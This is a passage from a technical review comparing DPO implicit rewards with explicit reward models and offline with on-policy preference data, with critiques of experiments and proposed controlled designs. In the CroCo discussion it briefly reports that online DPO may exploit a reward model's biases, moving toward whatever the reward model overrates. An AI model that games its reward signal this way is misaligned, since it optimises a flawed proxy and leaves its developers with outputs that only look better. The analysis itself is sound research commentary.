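The implicit reward may be weaker because writing a good answer is harder than recognising one. A higher implicit reward means a higher probability relative to the reference model, so a DPO model seems to need both skills, while an explicit reward model only needs to recognise good answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this explanation on the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Checking a proposed cycle is quick, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one in every network.

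The experiment used 1,000 training prompts and 200 test prompts, each describing a network of ten points with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The chosen response listed the points in an order that forms such a cycle, and the rejected response in an order that doesn't. The model, Pythia 1B, trained on these pairs for 15 passes, with β = 0.01 for the implicit reward. The results are averages over three seeds.

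| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one, although the model that defines it never produced a correct cycle for any training or test prompt. Results were similar for networks of eight and twelve points, and for other learning rates and values of β. An implicit reward can therefore rank answers accurately even when correct ones are difficult to generate.

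Razin and colleagues also prove, more generally, that an implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). So if the reference model almost never answers correctly, the trained model can remain a poor generator.

With a small β, however, that factor can be very large. At β = 0.01, a margin of 0.1 corresponds to a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A random ordering of ten points has a 1 in 181,440 chance of tracing a given cycle. If the reference model did as well as random ordering, a margin of 0.1 over every wrong response would raise its success rate to about 11%. At that rate, Razin and colleagues, who drew one response per prompt, would have seen more than a hundred correct cycles among the 1,200 prompts. They saw none, so either the reference model was far worse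 than random ordering, perhaps because it rarely produced a well-formed list, or the implicit reward of the correct response doesn't exceed that of every wrong response by 0.1.

Each network has its ten planted links plus a fifth of the remaining 35 possible ones, about 17 out of 45. If the rejected orderings were random, about six of the ten steps in each would join points that have no link. A model could then rank nearly every pair correctly by noticing a few of these, even if it couldn't tell a correct cycle from one with a single error. The experiment refutes the claim that an implicit reward must learn to generate before it can rank, but it doesn't test ranking when the wrong answers are nearly right.

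### Dependence on particular words

Razin and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that implicit rewards depend more on the exact words of a response. They derive it by following a single update with a frozen backbone. For an explicit reward model, the reward of a new response changes by

learning rate × update weight × h(new) · [ h(chosen) − h(rejected) ].

The words affect the reward only through their hidden states, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. In an invented example, "yes" is preferred to "no" in the training pair, and the hidden states are (1, 0.2) after "yes", (−1, 0.1) after "no", (0.9, 0.3) after "certainly" and (−0.8, 0.2) after "nope". The update moves u in the direction (2, 0.1). Leaving out the two common factors, the reward of "certainly" rises by 1.83 and that of "nope" falls by 1.58, so the model now ranks "certainly" above "nope" without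 having trained on either word.

The implicit reward depends on the output matrix, which has one row of weights for each token. When each response is a single token and "yes" is preferred to "no", a DPO update raises the row for "yes", lowers the row for "no" and leaves all other rows unchanged. The log-ratio between unseen words such as "certainly" and "nope" therefore doesn't change, and their reward margin stays at zero. Razin and colleagues prove that under these conditions both explicit and implicit reward models fit the training pairs perfectly, but the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen words stays at 50% however long training runs.

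In longer responses, the implicit reward can even move the wrong way. The effect of training on one chosen word at one position of a new response is proportional to the inner product of the two hidden states, multiplied by

(1 if the words are the same, otherwise 0) − p(new word in the training context) − p(training word in the new context) + overlap.

The overlap is the sum, over all words, of the product of their probabilities in the two contexts. Suppose both contexts give "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "certainly" 0.4, with the rest spread thinly over other words. Training on "yes" has a coefficient of 0.41 for "yes" and −0.49 for "certainly". Because probabilities sum to one, raising "yes" lowers "certainly", even though they mean the same thing. With one-word responses to a single prompt, the update on the rejected word cancels this effect when the model compares two unseen words. In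 longer responses the contexts differ, so the effects may not cancel.

To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses were sentences such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones were the likes of "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward model ranked the original sentences perfectly on new prompts. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit ones were about 2% accurate.

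A score of 2% means that the implicit reward was almost always higher for the wrong sentence. The test used only two paraphrases of each kind, so one accidental cue could reverse nearly every comparison. Both agreeing paraphrases start with "My", as do two of the four rejected training sentences, so training may have taught the models to penalise that opening. The models would still be relying on surface words, but 2% is a poor estimate of how implicit rewards handle paraphrases in general.

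In the same experiment, Razin and colleagues also probed the frozen backbone. Before any preference training, they computed the widest-margin linear separator between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected training sentences. It ranked 100% of the paraphrased pairs correctly for instruction-tuned models and about 97% for base models. The hidden states therefore already contained the distinction between chosen and rejected sentences, even though the implicit rewards did not generalise to the paraphrases.

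### Six models on UltraFeedback

Razin and colleagues then trained six models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained all the weights for five passes over 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using three seeds. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. The researchers judged 39 of the 40 paraphrases they read to be faithful. The table gives the average reward accuracy in per cent.

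| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2 | 64.6 | 10.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 10.8 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 2.9 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 5.0 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | −22.4 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 0.1 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | −7.6 |

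Both kinds of model averaged above 99.3% accuracy and below 0.04 loss on the training pairs. Because both fitted these pairs almost completely, limited capacity and failed optimisation can't explain a ten-point gap between them on new UltraFeedback pairs. The gap arose because they learned different rules from the training pairs.

It is less clear whether those rules differ mainly in their reliance on words. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of both kinds of model by six to seven points, so the gap hardly changed. Translation, which replaces almost every word, lowered the explicit model's score by nine to eleven points but the implicit reward's by only about three, so the gap shrank. If dependence on particular words were the whole explanation, the gap should have widened. Razin and colleagues treat the original test set as a mild change of wording too, because new responses use different words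 from the training responses. That would account for the gap on the original pairs but not for its shrinking in French and Spanish. Each test set has only 200 pairs, so the smaller differences are also uncertain.

After training on 1,000 mathematics pairs from RewardMATH, both kinds of model scored 97% on new pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which Razin and colleagues regard as similar problems in different wording, the explicit model scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. After training on UltraFeedback, however, the implicit reward had scored far higher than the explicit model on those RewardBench pairs. Neither type of reward therefore generalises better in every case, and Razin and colleagues say that factors other than wording probably contribute.

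They also ruled out two other causes. The gap remained when they trained explicit models on the hidden states of all tokens in a response, so the last hidden state isn't the source of the advantage. It also remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward. The large reference handicaps in the earlier training runs can make a ranking slower to correct, but they don't explain this difference in generalisation.

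Another variant keeps the output matrix. The model reads the prompt and response and is then asked whether the answer is correct. The reward is its probability of replying "Yes". This version scored 71.4% on the original UltraFeedback pairs, much closer to the explicit model's score than to the implicit reward's. So a token probability can express the judgement quite well when the model gives it after reading the response. The implicit reward does worse because it is calculated from the probabilities of the response's own words.

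### Results with fewer pairs

The average gap on new UltraFeedback pairs was 10.6 points in Razin and colleagues' experiment, which used 2,000 training pairs, and less than 2 points in Lin and colleagues' experiment, which used on the order of 100,000. The models and recipes differ, but we would expect this pattern if the implicit reward needs more data to learn the same preferences.

Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on training sets of 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, once with DPO and once as an explicit reward model, with a linear layer in place of the output matrix. They did this for two kinds of label, one recording which answer was better and the other which was safer. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs. For both kinds of label, the explicit reward model did better than DPO on new pairs as the training set shrank, as their sample-size bounds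 predict.

A floor of 85% controls for training fit less strictly than Razin and colleagues' 99.3%, because a model at 86% and a model at 99% would both pass. Smaller datasets also meant shorter training, since three passes in batches of eight come to 375 updates on 1,000 pairs and 3,375 on 9,000. Both methods again used one learning rate without extensive tuning, so the DPO models may have needed more updates on the small sets. Continuing every run until its training loss settled would remove this doubt.

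### Generalisation or capacity

In these experiments, most of the measured gap looks like a difference in generalisation. Where the explicit and implicit reward models both fitted the training pairs almost perfectly, a large gap remained on new pairs, and this gap nearly disappeared with much more data from the same source. But a model with billions of weights can easily fit 2,000 pairs, so this evidence doesn't rule out a capacity limit on a wider range of prompts. If there were such a limit, the implicit reward would stop improving with more data while the explicit model kept improving, even after each was tuned separately.

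However, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* that policies trained on offline data classified even their training pairs less accurately than a separate preference model did. Poor generalisation can't explain a gap on training pairs, so the policies were either limited in capacity or not trained to the minimum of their loss.

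However, their preference model read both responses at once, unlike a linear layer that scores each response separately. It can therefore compare the responses point by point and represent circular preferences, such as the earlier triangle, which neither the policy nor a single-score reward model can reproduce. To find out how much of the shortfall comes from token probabilities, an experimenter would have to train the policy, a model that scores one response at a time, and a model that reads both, all on the same backbone and pairs. If the single-score model fitted the training pairs no better than the policy, the paired model's advantage would come from reading the two responses together.

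## Exchanging offline data for on-policy data

A model may fit its preference pairs well and still write poor answers because the pairs contain the wrong responses to train on. Offline data are a fixed set of pairs, often with responses written by other models, while the responses in on-policy data come from the model being trained, at or near its current state. Switching from offline to on-policy data can improve the answers without changing the model or the loss, so a shortfall caused by the data source is easy to mistake for a capacity limit or an optimisation failure.

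Suppose a stronger model wrote both responses in a pair, in a style the model in training almost never uses. Training moves the log-ratio between them by 30 nats, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.049. Both responses may still be so unlikely that the model never writes either, and its own answers may hardly have changed. An experimenter who sees a flat win rate might switch to a larger model or try another optimiser, even though the current model has already fitted the pair.

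### What the pairs leave undetermined

The pairs fix only the ratios between the responses they contain, as the earlier three-response example from Azar and colleagues showed. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that this can be disastrous even when the implicit rewards of the covered responses are almost exactly right.

A numerical example of their construction has three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of almost 0.5 each and the third a probability of one in a million. Raters compare only the first two and split evenly, so both have a reward of 0, and the reference model already minimises the DPO loss. A policy with probabilities of 0.18, 0.18 and 0.63 has the same loss. At β = 0.1, its implicit rewards for the first two responses are −0.1, close to the true value of 0. But it usually writes the third response, which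 the raters never compared, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 8 nats.

Two-stage training would penalise that divergence, because it estimates the KL term from the policy's own samples. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 2R/β. The data then need to cover only the policies within that limit, whereas DPO's guarantee requires coverage of every policy. The weaker requirement can still be hard to meet. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, and a policy within it can still make some responses vastly more probable than the reference model does.

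A restricted policy class can make up for missing coverage. In an invented example, three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the preference pairs compare only the first two. A policy with a single weight, whose log-probabilities rise in proportion to the reward, can fit those pairs exactly at β = 1. Its probabilities are then 9%, 24% and 67%, so it favours the best response even though no pair includes it. A policy with a separate weight for each response can fit the pairs just as well, but they don't determine the probability it gives the third response. In this example the smaller model gives better answers, so using a larger one would be the wrong remedy.

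Song and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in simulations. When 100 responses shared 16 features and the preference pairs covered only half of the responses, DPO raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not in any pair. When 500 responses shared no features, DPO moved probability to unseen responses regardless of their quality.

They also tested a remedy, hybrid preference optimisation, on language models. It keeps the DPO loss on the offline pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the model's own unlabelled samples. (It is also abbreviated HyPO, but is different from the method from Yuan and colleagues described earlier.) On Reddit summaries, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% for Pythia 2.8B and from 42.2% to 46.4% for Pythia 1.4B. For the 2.8B model, it also lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats.

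Both methods used the same pairs, labels and model, so the model could do better than DPO's lower win rate. But the extra penalty changes the objective, and ordinary DPO would also have stayed closer to the reference model with a larger β or if stopped earlier. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show how much the on-policy samples contributed.

### One set of labels, two sources of responses

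Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) based their comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* on KL divergence. They used T5 models, which are now old, and four datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness set, Anthropic's harmlessness set, and Chatbot Arena votes. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to stand in for human raters. They used it to relabel the training pairs and later to judge the trained models' answers.

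The policies had 770 million parameters. Offline training applied the IPO loss directly to the relabelled pairs. For online training, Tang and colleagues first used those pairs to train a second preference model of the same size. The policy then generated two responses to each prompt, this proxy model picked the better one, and the policy was trained on the resulting pair with the IPO loss. The online policy therefore received no additional golden labels.

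The online run used a single configuration of 4,000 steps, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.1. The offline runs covered learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and run lengths of 4,000 and 20,000 steps. Tang and colleagues pooled the offline checkpoints and plotted win rate against KL divergence. The opponent for the win rate was a policy trained online with the golden model itself.

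Under both online and offline training, win rate rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. At the same KL divergence, the online policy generally did better. Its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, by a larger margin for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Arena.

The paper gives two conventions for β. The loss in the main text sets the target for the log-ratio gain at β/2, which is 0.05 nats at β = 0.1. The version in the appendix implies 1/(2β), or 5 nats. Only the appendix version fits the paper's statement that a larger β means stronger regularisation, and it matches the IPO target described earlier. Under that version, the grid covers targets of 5, 1 and 0.5 nats, so every change from the default β strengthened the regularisation. A smaller β might have helped the offline runs, although the higher learning rate and longer training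 also let them move further from the reference policy.

This first comparison changes the labeller as well as the source of the responses, because the golden model labels the offline pairs and the proxy labels the online ones. The proxy is less accurate, which should hurt the online policy, but it is also an extra network that may generalise better than the policy. Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations for the gap.

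### Coverage, order and quality

Online training may work better because it covers more responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained new policies on the same pairs in random order, trying several learning rates and values of β. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run, apart from small numerical differences. In random order, the pairs worked little better than ordinary offline data on most of the datasets.

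Coverage alone therefore can't explain the gap on those datasets. Capacity can't explain why the shuffled runs fell short of the online run either, since they used the same network, pairs and labels and differed only in the order of the pairs. A shuffled run trains on pairs from late in the online run while its own policy is still near the start and would rarely generate such responses. Light shuffling did no harm, so the data don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

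On Arena, however, the shuffled data came much closer to the online result, so covering the right responses in any order may be almost enough to match it.

An effect of data order suggests an optimisation problem, which one further measurement could confirm. The experimenter would compare the average loss of the online run's final weights on the whole saved set with that of a shuffled run at the same β. If the online weights have the lower loss, the shuffled run failed to find better weights that exist, which is an optimisation failure by definition. If they have the higher loss, the shuffled run minimised the loss more successfully even though it writes worse answers.

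The second explanation was that offline responses are too poor to learn from. Tang and colleagues took the online policy after 4,000 steps, had it write both responses in every pair, and used the golden model to label the pairs. Offline training on these pairs for 20,000 steps improved only slightly on the starting model, so better responses were not sufficient.

This result need not conflict with theory. Tang and colleagues think it does because they read the closed-form IPO optimum as an improvement on the policy that generated the data, but the optimum maximises the win rate against that policy minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A strong enough penalty can make the optimum worse than the policy that generated the data. Their other suggestion, that the strong policy generates too narrow a range of responses for the formula to apply, fits the coverage results above.

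They also paired responses from the online policy at 800 steps with responses from 4,000 steps, and responses from the starting model with responses from 800 steps. A large difference in quality between the two responses didn't help by itself. Results were better when the starting model had written at least one response in the pair. The original pairs, which resemble that model's own output, were hard to improve on.

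### Classification, loss and model size

The third explanation concerned ranking accuracy. The preference models ranked roughly 70 to 90% of the training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70% by implicit reward, so the online policy did train with a more accurate ranker. But a policy's own ranking accuracy had little to do with how well it wrote. The online policies scored below 50% on the golden-labelled pairs and still wrote better answers than the offline policies, and among the offline runs accuracy hardly correlated with win rate.

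The offline policies' ceiling of 70% remains unexplained. The labels came from one fixed model, so disagreement between raters can't explain it. IPO's finite target can't explain it either, since even a small positive margin counts as correct. Training on nested subsets of the pairs, as in the memorisation test, would help to show whether training or limited capacity caused the ceiling.

Next, Tang and colleagues replaced the IPO loss with ordinary fine-tuning on the better response of each pair, which they call Best-of-2. This loss has no term that lowers a response's probability. The gap between online and offline training persisted on two of the three datasets, summarisation and helpfulness, but on Arena offline training did as well or slightly better. So contrasting two responses isn't the whole cause of the gap. With Best-of-2, training on the shuffled online data did about as well as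 online training, which suggests that order matters mainly when the loss also lowers the probability of some responses.

To test the last explanation, limited policy size, they trained policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters against the same proxy. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly and didn't close. On two of three datasets, the gap between online training and the shuffled data narrowed much more. These results suggest that size doesn't fully explain the gap within that range, though it may contribute. The larger policies were also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capacity.

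*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), by Gokul Swamy and colleagues, examines why online training should help when the proxy learned everything from the same pairs. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper links the case in which the policy can't represent its target to a gap between generation and verification, meaning that judging an answer is easier than producing one.

On this view, the preference pairs may be enough to learn a good reward model but not enough to learn a good policy directly, and scoring the policy's own samples lets the reward model guide its training. This explanation doesn't require a capacity limit, because a reward model can also be easier to learn from finite data, as in the earlier sample-size bounds. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment in the last section doesn't contradict it, because it tested how well an implicit reward ranks answers, not how the policy learns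 to generate them.

### When fresh samples help

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, varied the age of the samples without changing the loss. Their models generated a batch of responses, a reward model scored them, and training used each response once, in fixed-size minibatches, before the models generated more. With a larger batch, the later updates used staler responses.

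They first trained with PPO on artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on length. When shorter was always better, the reference model rarely wrote the best responses, and fresher samples led to shorter responses in fewer updates. The differences were even larger when the preference data had an unusual distribution of lengths. When the best length was the dataset average, about 203, the age of the samples made almost no difference.

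DPO showed the same pattern. With pairs sampled from the current policy and labelled by a reward model, it learned faster and reached a better result than offline DPO in the first two tasks, but not in the third. So the benefit depends on how far the policy has to move, which could also explain why the benefit varied between Tang and colleagues' datasets.

PPO did about as well with eight updates on each sample as with one, probably because it discounts responses that have become too unlike the current policy's. A best-of-N method, which fine-tunes on the highest-scoring of several samples, improved with two updates per sample but got worse with many. A failure with old samples can therefore come from how the algorithm handles them, even when the network has enough capacity.

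Tajwar and colleagues argue that capacity partly explains why the probability of chosen responses falls. In a small simulation, IPO raised that probability when there were few prompts, but with more prompts it lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected responses. On real data, both probabilities fell for Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm, while the probability of chosen responses rose for Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. The real-data comparison changes the dataset as well as the model, and Tajwar and colleagues point out that UltraFeedback's responses differ more from each other.

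### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

Results on a newer model suggest that the samples need only be fairly recent. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, started every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often they copied the trained weights to the program that generated responses. Their offline run never updated that copy, so all its preference pairs came from the starting model. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model chose the best and worst of several responses to general instructions.

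The table gives accuracy on Math500, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval with a GPT-4 judge, and the score on ArenaHard with a GPT-4o judge, all in per cent.

| Generating copy updated | Math500 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
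| Every 5 updates | not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Every update (online DPO) | 58 to 59 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

In mathematics, updating the copy every 100 steps gained as much as fully online training. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' experiments, in which light shuffling did no harm. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response with others for the same prompt, gave similar results to online DPO.

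Llama 3.1 8B can evidently do better than its offline scores, so capacity wasn't what limited them. The cause of the gain is less certain, because in some runs Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model together with the generating copy. That resets every reward margin to zero and lets the policy drift further from the starting model, which may account for part of any gain in those runs. An offline run that updates its reference model on the same schedule would separate this effect from the effect of on-policy data.

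On-policy data don't always help. *CroCo* (2026) compared offline and online DPO on EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, using a set of Danish tasks. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 points over the baseline by step 200 and kept the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline and varied more.

According to the paper, online training exploits the reward model's biases because the policy keeps moving toward whatever the reward model overrates. This explanation is plausible, but a fixed dataset labelled by the same reward model contains its biases too. Repeating both runs with a different reward model would test the explanation. In any case, the policy's capacity can't explain the flat online result, since offline DPO did better with the same model.

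### Changing only the source

A clean test changes only where the responses come from. Every run starts from the same weights and uses the same prompts, loss, reference model, number of distinct pairs and number of updates. One labeller judges all the pairs, so the experimenter relabels any existing ones. The rule for choosing pairs must also stay the same, because taking the best and worst of eight samples gives a larger difference in quality than taking two at random.

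Each data source needs its own hyperparameter sweep of the same size, since a recipe tuned on offline data may not suit on-policy data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes sweeps over learning rate, β and batch size for both offline and online DPO. Its scores are comparable only within a table, because the checkpoints and evaluation suite versions changed between experiments. The final comparison should use several seeds and equal KL divergence.

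A series of runs can then change one thing at a time.

| First run | Second run | Likely reason if the second does better |
|---|---|---|
| Old pairs, original labels | Old pairs, relabelled | The labels |
| Old pairs, relabelled | Pairs written by the starting model | Responses closer to what the model writes |
| Pairs written by the starting model | Pairs refreshed during training | Responses that follow the model as it changes |
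| Refreshed pairs, saved and shuffled | The same pairs in their original order | The path of training |

A gain in any row counts against a pure capacity explanation. Both runs use the same policy class, so the better weights were also available to the first run, and its result was not the best this model could do. Capacity may still contribute, since online DPO can beat offline DPO even when the policy class is too small, as the theory section showed.

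This doesn't show that the first run was badly optimised, because the labels or the pairs changed in the first three rows. The loss comparison suggested for the shuffled runs can determine whether it was, by scoring the second run's weights on the first run's data with the same β and reference model. A lower loss than the first run reached would establish an optimisation failure, while a higher loss would mean that the first run's task was a poor guide to writing good answers.

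Tang and colleagues' online policies probably belong to the second case. With a target of 5 nats, an untrained model has an IPO loss of 25 on every pair, because its log-ratio gain is zero. The online policies ranked fewer than half of the offline pairs correctly by implicit reward. If their average gain on those pairs was zero or less, their offline loss was at least 25. That is no better than before training, even though they wrote much better answers. A better optimiser would not have led offline training to those weights, because minimising the offline loss would have moved the model away from them.

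If switching from offline to on-policy data makes no difference, the experimenter should check how far the policy had to move before suspecting capacity. In Tajwar and colleagues' average-length task, the reference model already wrote good responses, so fresh samples could add little. The experimenter can repeat the exchange on prompts where the labeller strongly prefers responses that the starting model rarely writes. If on-policy data don't help there either, the remaining possible causes include the labeller, the shared training recipe and the policy's capacity.
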